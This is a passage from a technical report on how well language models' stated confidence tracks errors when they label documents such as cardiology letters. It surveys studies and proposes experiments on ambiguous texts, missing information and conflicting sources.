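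Staliūnaitė and colleagues reached a similar result with six measures of uncertainty based on token probability and repeated sampling. Error rates rose steeply with uncertainty on clear questions but changed little with it on ambiguous ones. The measures also barely detected ambiguity. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, they separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. Detection based on the model's internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the model apparently had some information about the ambiguity that these measures did not capture.

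Part of the failure arises because a question can have several acceptable answers. For the number of levels in Pac-Man, valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the point after which the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on the spread of the model's answers gave a 74% chance of error, although either answer would have been acceptable. A test against a majority label accepts only one answer. If five cardiologists vote three to two for "no", a "yes" is wrong, so wavering between the two labels is a better warning of error than it was for Pac-Man. The theorem and the experiments are therefore a reason to test confidence separately on ambiguous documents, but they don't show that it will fail there.

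*MAQA* (2024) is more encouraging. Uncertainty measures lost much less of their ability to separate right from wrong answers on ambiguous questions than on questions with several correct answers, such as a request for a list. The paper attributes this to the fact that most of the ambiguous questions still call for a single answer, so models tend to treat them like ordinary questions. That protects the measures' accuracy, but it also means a model can miss the ambiguity.

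The emotion-labelling study by Inoshita and colleagues is a closer match to document labelling, although its annotators were not experts and its measure was repeated sampling. Four general models labelled Reddit comments with 28 emotion categories, 40 times per comment. The correlation between how divided the models' answers were and how divided the annotators were was only 0.20 to 0.24. The small panels explain part of that, but a much smaller model trained on labels from the same collection reached 0.47 against the same annotators. (The trained model may have had an advantage if some of the test comments were in its training data.)

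People who disagree about a text can still be fairly confident in their readings. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five annotators judged whether a short text supported a statement and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence fell only from 5.39 where all five agreed to 4.67 where they split three to two. The uncertainty of the 13 open models tested, measured from token probabilities, was only weakly related to the annotators' uncertainty.

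If a model reads a letter as a single careful cardiologist would, it may therefore be as confident in a contested reading as in an uncontested one, unless the prompt asks for the vote share. Burleigh's prompt did not ask for it, which may be one reason the drop was small.

### Explanations for the clustering

When confidence does drop on texts that divide experts, there are at least four possible reasons. They call for different remedies.

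The most attractive explanation for why confidence would be low where experts disagree is that competing readings split the probability. Take a letter that says "no decompensated heart failure". One reader concludes that the patient doesn't have heart failure, and another that the patient has it but is stable. If the model gives weight to both readings, neither label gets nearly all the probability, and the ambiguity itself may lower the stated confidence too.

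This works only if the model finds both readings. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the part of it that a given model can recognise. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model knows only the 2016 film, the ambiguity can't lower its confidence. In their tests, larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of finding them all. A model that has never learned how cardiologists use "decompensated" could likewise label the letter "no" with high confidence, and the letter would be among the 64 that pass unflagged.

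Even if a model finds both readings, it can drop one of them as it reasons. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined the probabilities that models assign to each possible score when grading a text. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation of those probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on one benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had committed to one line of argument before it reached the score. These were token probabilities from a 2024 model, and stated confidence may behave differently. Burleigh's models reasoned briefly before answering, and their confidence still dropped on split decisions.

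A less flattering explanation is that the model lowers its stated confidence in response to hedges such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", whether or not they make the label doubtful. In *GeneReL*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) deliberately based confidence grades on wording. They used Claude models to build a database of 13,710 relationships between genes, extracted from papers on the plant *Arabidopsis*. They graded a relationship "high" if the paper reported a definite experimental result and "low" if it speculated. The grades were 90.2% high, 9.5% medium and 0.3% low.

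Park and colleagues say these grades reflect the wording of the claims and how faithfully the system parsed them, not whether the claims are true. The grades don't reliably identify extraction errors either, because the software can match a gene's name incorrectly even when an author is certain that one gene activates another. In a check of 100 high-confidence extractions, about 90% were accurate. In another 100, chosen from gene pairs missing from an established database, only 69% were accurate, mostly because the system had trouble identifying the genes.

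*GeneReL* illustrates the possibility that models copy hedges when nobody asks them to, but it is not evidence that they do. The possibility is easy to overlook because hedged texts are often ambiguous too. Some hedged texts are easy to label, however. If a codebook tells annotators to record "no" for anything weaker than "probable heart failure", then "cannot exclude heart failure" is an easy "no", and low confidence in that label would be a mistake. "No decompensated heart failure" is ambiguous but contains no hedge, so a model that relied on hedges would miss the ambiguity.

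Experts can disagree about a clear text when the codebook is unclear. A cardiologist may write, "I think heart failure is possible but less likely than not." Everyone understands the sentence, but experts will disagree on the label if the codebook doesn't say whether a suspicion counts as "yes". The study of political texts by Nakamura and colleagues seems to have had this problem, since better rules raised agreement without any change to the texts.

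In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts and a model used a codebook with four labels for what happens to a chatbot's claim after a user challenges it. Agreement between the model and an expert (a kappa of 0.52) was about the same as between the two experts (0.54), which suggests that the boundaries between labels were hard to apply. But where both experts chose the same label, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into two, whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85.2%. Fewer labels always make agreement easier, but a rise this large suggests that the model drew the finer boundaries in a different place from the experts. The researchers didn't collect confidence ratings. If the model had stated high confidence where it differed from both experts, it would have looked simply wrong, even though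 the codebook may have been partly to blame.

Finally, the item may be hard but not ambiguous. A letter might run to twelve pages, with the decisive test result in a table on page nine. Experts who read too quickly will disagree, and a model may lose confidence for similar reasons, but a careful reader will find the one right answer. This is the explanation that Burleigh's data can't exclude. More time or a stronger model would resolve such an item, but extra time won't settle what "no decompensated heart failure" means.

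### Rewriting the text and asking again

Correlations can't separate these explanations, because hedges, open boundaries, length and real ambiguity tend to occur in the same documents. The team can separate them experimentally by changing one feature of a document or the codebook, keeping everything else the same, and asking the model again for its label and confidence.

| Explanation | A change that should raise confidence | A change that should make little difference |
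|---|---|---|
| Competing readings | Reword the phrase so that it has one meaning | Remove a hedge that the codebook already covers |
| Copied hedges | Remove a hedge without changing the correct label | Clarify an ambiguous phrase that has no hedge |
| Open boundary in the codebook | Add a rule that covers the case | Reword the text without moving it off the boundary |
| Merely hard | Cut the document to the relevant passage | Add a rule for a case that was never in doubt |

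More than one of the explanations may be right, so several changes may have an effect.

For "no decompensated heart failure", the team would write one version that says "she has heart failure, which is stable" and another that says "she does not have heart failure". The model should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, with high confidence in both. The team needs both versions because if it only resolved letters towards "no", a model that favoured "no" would seem to have understood the clarification.

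New experts should label the rewritten letters as well, because a rewrite that looks clearer to its author may not be clearer to others. Riedler and colleagues showed the same annotators each statement twice, once with a text and once with the photograph that the text described. The photograph showed details that the text omitted, but disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 items and rose for 85, and the average hardly changed. Extra information can raise new questions, so the team should keep only the rewrites on which experts agree more than on the originals.

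In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on questions without documents. They collected ten answers to each question from one model and selected the questions whose answers varied most. A second model read the ten answers and judged whether they varied because the question was ambiguous, because the first model lacked knowledge, or both. The researchers then clarified the questions and collected ten new answers to each.

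With Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous questions, clarification reduced uncertainty by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 24% where it was missing knowledge, and 28% where it was both. With GPT-3.5, the reductions were 42%, 30% and 32%. The larger reductions for ambiguity support the idea that clarification mainly helps with ambiguity, but 24% to 30% is a large reduction for questions that supposedly weren't ambiguous.

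Some of the drop in uncertainty may have nothing to do with clarification. The researchers had selected questions with unusually high uncertainty on the first try, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. The same would happen to hospital letters that a team selected for low confidence. The team therefore needs to resubmit the original letters unchanged, and also submit versions with an irrelevant edit of similar length, such as a rewritten paragraph about travel arrangements. The team can attribute to clarification only the rise in confidence beyond what these controls show.

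The test should include letters that split the experts and letters on which they were unanimous, with some in each group on which the model was confident and some on which it was unsure. The most informative letters are those that split the experts but on which the model was confident, because a review based on low confidence would miss them. The model's confidence on these letters can hardly rise, so the team should check whether its label changes between the two rewrites. If it labels both rewrites correctly but gave the original letter 95%, it can handle each reading when the text spells it out but did not detect that the original allowed both. The team could then try asking it to list the readings that would justify each label before it states a confidence.

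About 40 letters per group is a sensible start. If the change in confidence varies by 15 points from letter to letter, 40 letters are enough to estimate the average change to within about 5 points. That would detect a recovery of the 8 points that Haiku lost on split decisions, but not of the single point that Gemini lost.

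## Incomplete documents: confidence when the answer is missing

If a hospital letter refers the reader to an echocardiogram report for the diagnosis and that page is missing, five cardiologists can all see that the answer isn't there. If the codebook has a label for this, they may all choose it. Vera Zúñiga called that label "unknown", but "not stated" is slightly clearer because it describes the letter rather than the patient.

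A model that answers "not stated", as the experts do, should be very confident, because its answer is almost certain to match theirs. If the model handles incomplete letters well, its low-confidence answers won't be concentrated among them, and the team can find these letters by their "not stated" label instead. The model should report low confidence when it answers "yes" or "no" without supporting evidence.

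### Four kinds of missing information

| Where the fact is | Example | Right label | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in the document | The echocardiogram page is missing and the letter gives no diagnosis | "Not stated" | High |
| Elsewhere in the file | Another clinic's letter gives the result | "Not stated" for this letter, the recorded result for the whole file | High in both cases, if the model has read what the label refers to |
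| Nowhere, because the event never happened | The letter mentions no fall because the patient did not fall | "No" or "not applicable", if the codebook has a rule for silence | High that the label follows the rule, but possibly lower that it is true of the patient |
| Nowhere, but the document supports a guess | The patient is breathless with swollen ankles | "Not stated", or the likelier diagnosis if the codebook asks for a best judgement | High for "not stated", but only as high as the evidence allows for a diagnosis |

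When a letter doesn't mention an event that may never have happened, the right confidence in answering "no" depends on how reliably doctors record such events. Suppose 20 of 100 patients had a fall, and letters mention 90% of falls. Then 82 letters won't mention a fall, 2 about patients who fell and 80 about patients who didn't. "No" is correct for 80 of those 82, or 98%. If letters mentioned only half of all falls, "no" would be correct for 80 of 90, or 89%.

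### Why confidence stays high

If 60% of patients with the same symptoms have heart failure, removing the echocardiogram from a patient's record should lower a model's confidence that the patient has heart failure from nearly 100% to about 60%. It may not fall that far, partly because models fill gaps from general knowledge.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. When the context was insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Sometimes they recalled the fact from training, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. This often works for trivia, but a model can't recall a patient's scan result that wasn't in its training data. It can only use the general pattern that breathlessness and swollen ankles often mean heart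 failure.

Giving models some text also seems to make them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of Joren and colleagues' questions when it had no documents and 52% when it had some. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of the drop is justified, because the documents answered some of the questions. But *NOVA* (2026) reports that average stated confidence rose even when researchers added irrelevant passages to a correct one.

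Results for token probability are mixed. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024), adding three unrelated documents raised Phi-3.5's average probability for its wrong answers to medical questions from 0.51 to 0.80, but left Llama 2's at 0.38.

Confidence can also stay high because the codebook has no label for missing information. A model that must choose "yes" or "no" can only indicate that information is missing by stating low confidence.

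### A checklist without "not applicable"

*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare 21,041 trial reports with CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain. For each item, the model read the article, explained its reasoning, and returned "MET" or "NOT MET" with low, medium or high confidence. The codebook lacked a label for items that did not apply.

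The model stated high confidence in 90.8% of its 886,788 judgements. These had a macro F1 of 0.95 (a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.31 for medium-confidence judgements. The model never stated low confidence. The high and medium grades separated more reliable judgements from less reliable ones well, but their calibration can't be assessed because "high" doesn't correspond to a particular percentage.

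Experts checked only a tiny part of the model's judgements. The F1 scores presumably come from 50 benchmark trials that other researchers had already annotated, since the other articles had no reference labels. Four reviewers, only one of them a clinician, also checked 2,210 judgements from 70 articles, about one judgement in 400. They rated 81% correct, 10% partially correct and 8% incorrect. They may have been more lenient because they were reviewing the model's answers rather than labelling the articles independently. Two people annotated ten articles, with a kappa of 0.64 between them.

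All four kinds of missing information appear in the study:

- By the model's count, only 16% of articles described how the trial concealed which treatment the next patient would get. Where the article really omits this, "NOT MET" is correct.
- Some trials describe their methods in a separate protocol or an online registry, which the model did not see. "NOT MET" can then be right about the article but wrong about the trial.
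- When a trial had made no changes to its protocol and so reported none, the model often treated the changes as unreported.
- The model sometimes guessed where a trial took place from the authors' affiliations.

The researchers analysed only high-confidence judgements, but they still had to drop four checklist items about events that may never happen, such as changes to a trial's methods. They acknowledge this probably inflates the model's overall performance. They plan to ask first whether the event occurred and then whether the article reported it. That should help, although if an article doesn't mention the event, it may still be unclear whether it occurred.

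### Experiments that remove information

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) reports the experiment most like the hospital letter with a missing page. The researchers showed four open models different parts of real emergency admission records for four abdominal diseases, such as the history alone or the history with a scan report. Each model diagnosed each version ten times, which gave a success rate. In a separate request, the model stated the probability that it could answer correctly from the information available.

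The models' stated confidence only loosely followed the evidence. Between versions of the same case, changes in confidence correlated with changes in success rate at 0.25 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.10 for Qwen3.5-4B. On cases from medical licensing exams, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.29, respectively.

The success rate often changed little when information was missing. The models chose the right disease more than 80% of the time on average, even though many versions lacked part of the record. For Kimi K2.6, the success rate changed by 0.1 or less in about three-quarters of the comparisons. Confidence should fall only if the missing information mattered, so unchanged confidence isn't necessarily a fault.

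The researchers also measured the probability that a model would choose "answer now" over "seek more information". In one exam case, a newborn had Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy confirms. Given only the history, Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 2 of 10 attempts, and its probability of "answer now" was 96%. With an X-ray report added, it named the disease in 4 of 10 attempts, and the probability was 99%. It succeeded every time only when it also had the biopsy. Across all three of the study's datasets, this internal probability was too high for Qwen3.5-9B, but it was too low for Kimi K2.6. A model's stated confidence may behave differently from this probability.

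Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used GPT-4.1 mini to find and delete key details from medical exam questions. To check whether the deletions mattered, they asked human annotators whether a model should now decline to answer. The annotators thought so in 78% of cases. The model declined in only 13% of those, although 71% of its refusals were appropriate. These percentages match 38 of 49, 5 of 38 and 5 of 7, so the sample was probably small. Without the annotators, the researchers would have wrongly faulted the model for answering questions in the remaining 22%.

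In their main experiments, Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty from token probabilities. Adding an option to abstain raised uncertainty more than deleting the details did, so much of the effect of missing information may go undetected if a codebook has no "not stated" label.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured stated confidence. They asked five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions, then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again.

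| Model | Average confidence, original | Average confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 97% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 24% |

GPT-5 lowered its confidence the most but usually still picked a wrong option. GPT-4o abstained twice as often as GPT-5 but remained confident. Average confidence is hard to interpret here because it includes confidence in "insufficient information" answers, which should be high.

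This experiment also removed the right answer from the options but left the facts in the questions unchanged, so a model that knew the answer might reasonably have looked for "none of the above". The results are therefore more relevant to a codebook that lacks the right label than to a letter with a missing page.

Small models can do much better when the answer is obviously missing and the instructions are clear. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters general-knowledge questions and five related passages that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the models to use only the passages and to abstain if these were not enough. The models answered at most 1% of the questions. Without the explicit instruction to abstain, one model answered 27% on one of the two question sets.

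With the instruction, the models attempted 79% of the questions whose answers were in the passages, down from 92% without it, and nearly half of the answers they stopped giving had been correct. A hospital letter is probably harder than Setiawan's test, because the symptoms that remain in the letter point towards a diagnosis.

### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

Kumaran's results suggest that declining to answer is related to stating low confidence, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports the same link in four models. Tests of abstention are therefore indirect evidence about stated confidence.

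The largest test of this kind in this report is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers 20 models and 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers and questions that leave out needed details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests why. It found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but still don't state this in their answers.

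These models are now old. The newer ones that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested mostly stated low confidence on unknowable questions, but those questions came without a document that might suggest an answer.

One remedy is to ask separately whether the document contains the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples that Joren and colleagues had labelled by hand. When they combined a similar judgement from a smaller model with the answering model's confidence, they usually predicted wrong answers better than from confidence alone. In some settings, accuracy rose by more than 10% on the questions the system answered rather than declined. On one dataset where the answering model was rarely right, the extra judgement made no difference.

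A team that extracts several facts from each letter should ask, for each fact, whether the letter states it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that documents may answer only part of a question, so a model should abstain on some parts but not on others. A letter may give the diagnosis but omit the date of the scan, and a single confidence for the whole letter would not show which fact is missing.

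### Deleting the decisive sentence from 50 letters

A team can run its own deletion experiment in four steps:

1. Choose 50 letters on which five cardiologists agreed, 25 labelled "yes" and 25 "no". Have the cardiologists mark the sentence that decided the label.
2. Delete that sentence and anything that repeats it, such as a diagnosis in the heading. As a control, make another copy of each original letter without an irrelevant sentence of similar length.
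3. Have five new cardiologists label the letters that lack the decisive sentence as "yes", "no" or "not stated". Mix in some intact letters so that they don't expect a gap in every one.
4. Ask the model for a label and a confidence on all three versions of each letter, in separate requests.

Suppose the model labelled all 50 original letters correctly with 95% confidence, and the control deletions changed nothing. The invented results after deleting the decisive sentence could look like this:

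| Experts' new label | Model's new label | Letters | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not stated" | "Not stated" | 21 | 95% | 90% |
| "Not stated" | "Yes" or "no" | 18 | 95% | 88% |
| Same as before | Same as before | 11 | 95% | 93% |

Average confidence fell from 95% to 90%, while accuracy fell from 100% to 64%. These averages combine three outcomes. On 21 letters, the model correctly identified that information was missing, so its high confidence was justified. On 11, the experts could still find the diagnosis, perhaps from the list of drugs, so there was no reason for the model's confidence to fall.

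On 18 of the 39 letters that no longer stated the answer (46%, 95% interval 32% to 61%), the model gave a diagnosis that the experts could not find in the letter, and it was still 88% confident. Sending low-confidence answers to a cardiologist would miss most of these errors, so the team should try a clearer instruction to answer "not stated", or a separate question about whether the letter contains the diagnosis.

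To test how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy when it has to guess, the team can remove "not stated" from the codebook, repeat the request for those 39 letters, and use the deleted sentences as the answer key. If the model guesses correctly on 27 letters, its confidence should average about 69%. This target applies only to a sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" letters. If most breathless patients in the archive have heart failure, higher confidence in "yes" could be right for the archive, and the team should weight the letters to match it before calling the model overconfident.

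## Conflicting sources: when contradiction lowers confidence and when it does not

Suppose letters from two clinics disagree about whether a patient has heart failure. If the letter that says "no" is four years older, five cardiologists would probably all record "yes", and a model should be confident in that label. If both letters date from the same week and both clinics did a scan, the cardiologists may split, and the model's confidence should fall. A model would be badly calibrated if it lowered its confidence at every contradiction or ignored them all.

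### Conflicts that experts can settle

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorted disagreements between sources by cause, using 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise classified each set of results independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. The sources agreed in 161 cases. In 62, some sources were outdated, and in only 5, some were wrong. Another 115 involved conflicting opinions or research findings, and in the remaining 115 the answers differed but could all be true.

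When sources conflict because one is outdated or mistaken, there is still one right answer, so an expert who spots the problem can be sure of the label. Experts are most likely to disagree when the sources give conflicting opinions. When the conflicting answers can all be true, the question put to annotators often needs revising. For example, findings of a weak heart in March and a normal one in June may both be accurate, so the codebook should specify which date counts.

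These counts don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts. Five cases of misinformation are too few to study, so *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) added a version with planted errors.

Five models named the right kind of conflict only 53% to 65% of the time. When the researchers had models name the kind before answering, the answers handled the conflict appropriately 9 percentage points more often on average. On contested questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning improved from 36% to 73%. It could describe a disagreement, but often didn't until it was prompted to identify the kind of conflict first. The researchers did not measure confidence in this experiment.

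A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If the task is to label what a letter records, the label should follow the letter, however unusual the diagnosis. When the label is instead a claim about the world, the model's knowledge is another source, and it may be better than the document.

### Two letters that disagree

The right confidence for a claim about the patient depends on how reliable each letter is. Suppose "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, and each letter is right or wrong independently of the other. Letter A says "yes" and comes from a clinic that is right 90% of the time. Letter B says "no" and comes from one that is right 70% of the time. Exactly one of them is right:

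- A right and B wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- A wrong and B right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

confidence in "yes" = 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) = 79%

If the two letters are equally reliable and the prior odds are even, the probability of heart failure is 50%, even if each clinic is right 99% of the time. If 60% of similar patients have heart failure, two equally reliable letters cancel out and leave the probability at 60%, while letters A and B raise it to 85%.

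The 79% is the chance that the patient has heart failure. If all five cardiologists trust clinic A more, they will all record "yes", and a model predicting their majority label should state nearly 100% confidence. If the codebook has a label for unresolved conflicts, high confidence in that label may also be right.

Copied sources break the calculation. Suppose two more letters say "no", each from a clinic that is right 70% of the time.

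| Letter saying "yes" | Letters saying "no" | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One, 90% reliable | One, 70% reliable | 79% |
| One, 90% reliable | Three independent, each 70% reliable | 41% |
| One, 90% reliable | One, 70% reliable, and two that copied it | 79% |

If the later doctors only repeated the earlier diagnosis, their letters add no new evidence, and treating them as independent would lead to the opposite answer. Experts may notice signs of repetition, such as identical wording or the phrase "known from previous letters", so they should record whether each letter reports a new examination.

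### How models weigh sources

Models don't seem to discount repeated copies of the same source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with different facts about a fictional person, building or other entity, so the models could not rely on memory. Most models favoured a government source over a newspaper, and either over an individual. But when the researchers repeated a social media user's table, every model switched to favouring that user's version over the government's.

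Repetition by the same user moved the models' answer probabilities by 30 points on average. When a second user supported the claim but the researchers listed both names above a single table, the probabilities moved by only 6 points. The models should have given more weight to a second independent source than to a repetition. Instructing them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences.

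Schuster and colleagues also tried adding a "Can't be answered" option. When the models were given two unattributed tables and no basis for choosing between them, eight of the 13 gave this option less than 10% probability. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59%.

Writing each source's reliability into the prompt may not make a model weight the sources correctly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave a Gemma and a Qwen model four-option questions along with the choice of a "predictor". Both models moved towards the predictor's choice even when its accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, or 0%, which means the choice must be wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. Gemma followed a wrong source 1.3% of the time when the prompt described it as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described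 it as 90% reliable. The stated reliability made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-32B.

### Health questions with opposing web pages

The most detailed evidence on calibration under conflict comes from Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes/no health questions. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, so the results may not apply to confidence that a model states in its response, such as "90%".

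The dataset in *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) was built from earlier evaluations of health search engines. Experts answered each question from scientific evidence, and trained assessors judged which answer each web page supported. The dataset has only 81 different questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, each with one or more pairs of opposing pages, for a total of 920 pairs.

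The models answered under five conditions. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Pages shown | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 | 0.230 |

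Calibration was worst by far when the models saw only the incorrect page, partly because the researchers scored answers on what is medically true, while the prompt told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that confidently repeated the page's claim was following instructions, and would have been right in a test of what the document says.

For models shown one correct and one incorrect page, 50% would be the wrong confidence because they also had their own knowledge. If the pages were equally reliable, they would cancel out and leave the models at the 82% accuracy they reached without either page. Accuracy was almost exactly 82% when the correct page came first, but 11 points lower when the incorrect page did.

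Adding the incorrect page to the correct one lowered confidence, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. When the incorrect page came second, average confidence fell by 4.8 points and accuracy by 9.1. When it came first, confidence fell by 6.0 points and accuracy by 20.2.

The researchers also made the opposite change, starting with the incorrect page and putting the correct one in front of it. Four of the six models became more certain, by 0.7 to 2.5 points on average. This increase may be justified. Li and colleagues, in their study of partial medical records, argue that confidence should change whenever the evidence changes the chance of being right, and here that chance nearly doubled. But the result also means that contradiction doesn't reliably lower confidence. Han and colleagues suggest that confidence often depends on which page dominates the answer rather than on the conflict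 itself.

Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by 2.1 to 19.3 points, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. Average confidence, however, differed by at most 2.2 points between the two orders.

In one case, Qwen3-8B was given two pages about whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered "yes" with the pages in one order and "no" with the order reversed, each time with a probability of almost 100%. Either answer would have looked safe to accept on its own.

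Larger models can also be sensitive to page order. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. Some smaller models did better with the correct page second, so the better position depends on the model.

**A score that accounts for conflict.** Han and colleagues then tried to identify which answers a system should withhold. They trained a simple statistical model, which they call a detector, to predict whether an answer was "confidently wrong", meaning wrong with a confidence above 70%. Its inputs were the language model's uncertainty and numerical representations of the question and pages. They combined the two signals as follows:

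score = (1 − α) · confidence − α · risk

Risk is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is confidently wrong, and α is 0.5. An answer with 95% confidence and 60% risk scores 0.175, while one with 80% confidence and 10% risk scores 0.35, so the system would accept the second answer first.

The table shows the average gain in accuracy on accepted answers, compared with ranking by confidence alone.

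| Coverage | Incorrect page only | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 20.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 25% | 33.4 points | 14.4 points |

When the model was given only the incorrect page, its confidence was useless for choosing which answers to accept. Accepting only the most confident quarter gave slightly lower accuracy than accepting all of them.

The gains probably overstate what a hospital could expect. The researchers trained a separate detector for each condition, so the one for the incorrect-first condition was trained only on examples in which the first page was wrong. Nobody can sort real letters that way in advance. The 920 pairs also share 81 questions. Unless the researchers kept all pairs for a question together in either the training or the test data, the detector could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong. Still,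 it is useful to know that the detector needed labelled errors, since a version trained to spot large drops in confidence did worse than confidence alone.

### Stated confidence under conflict

*NOVA* provides the closest test of verbalised confidence. The researchers gave small open models a question and a passage with the correct answer, then added two generated passages that supported wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.093 with the correct passage alone to between 0.445 and 0.525 with the contradicting passages, depending on the order of the passages. Confidence stayed at about the same level in the two question sets for which the researchers plotted it. AUROC fell from 0.684 to between 0.431 and 0.599, so in some orders the model's wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

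Accuracy was bound to suffer because two of the three passages were false. If three equally reliable passages give three different answers, confidence in any of them should be at most a third, unless the model has some other reason to prefer one. But a model can notice a contradiction and still state high confidence. In one example, three passages named three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. The model noted the conflict in its reasoning, chose a wrong planet and stated 80% confidence. After training on noisy documents, it stated 10%.

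The researchers prompted models to rely on their own knowledge when passages conflict and to ignore irrelevant passages, which helped a little. On a mixture of conflicting and irrelevant passages, the prompt lowered the ECE of four models by 0.03 to 0.10, but AUROC fell for three of them. The rule about conflicts is also poor for hospital letters, because the model has no knowledge of its own about the patient.

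The models were least badly calibrated when the correct passage came last, unlike in the study by Han and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and confidence measures, but it is still risky to assume that putting the most trusted letter first will help.

### Other tests of conflicting evidence

Many tests of conflicting evidence don't measure confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Some documents support different valid answers, some contain planted errors and some are irrelevant. The best standard method, using Llama 3.3 70B, produced the exact set of valid answers for only 32.6% of questions. Performance fell as the number of supporting documents varied more between answers. These results show that models have trouble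 with mixed evidence, but RAMDocs doesn't score calibration or abstention.

A later benchmark, from *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026), is closer to hospital letters in that it uses invented company facts that no model could have learned in training. Each question comes with one correct document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The paper's method uses internal confidence to choose which document to follow, but the benchmark scores the answers, not that confidence. It also leaves out conflicts of authority and interpretation, the conflicts most likely to divide cardiologists.

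Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, do measure calibration, using a score calculated outside the answering model. A smaller model reads each passage and divides a total weight of 1 between the possible answers and "undecided". For two passages, the conflict is:

K = Σ (weight of answer r in the first passage) × (weight of answer s in the second), over all pairs where r and s differ

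Suppose one letter gives "yes" a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the other gives "no" a weight of 0.7 and leaves 0.3 undecided. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the weight that both leave undecided is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Both numbers add to the uncertainty, but keeping them separate distinguishes letters that contradict each other from letters that contain too little information. The system then answers, explains the disagreement or abstains. Its expected calibration error on a set of ambiguous questions was 0.122, which the researchers report as an improvement.

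### Does low confidence cluster on conflicting sources?

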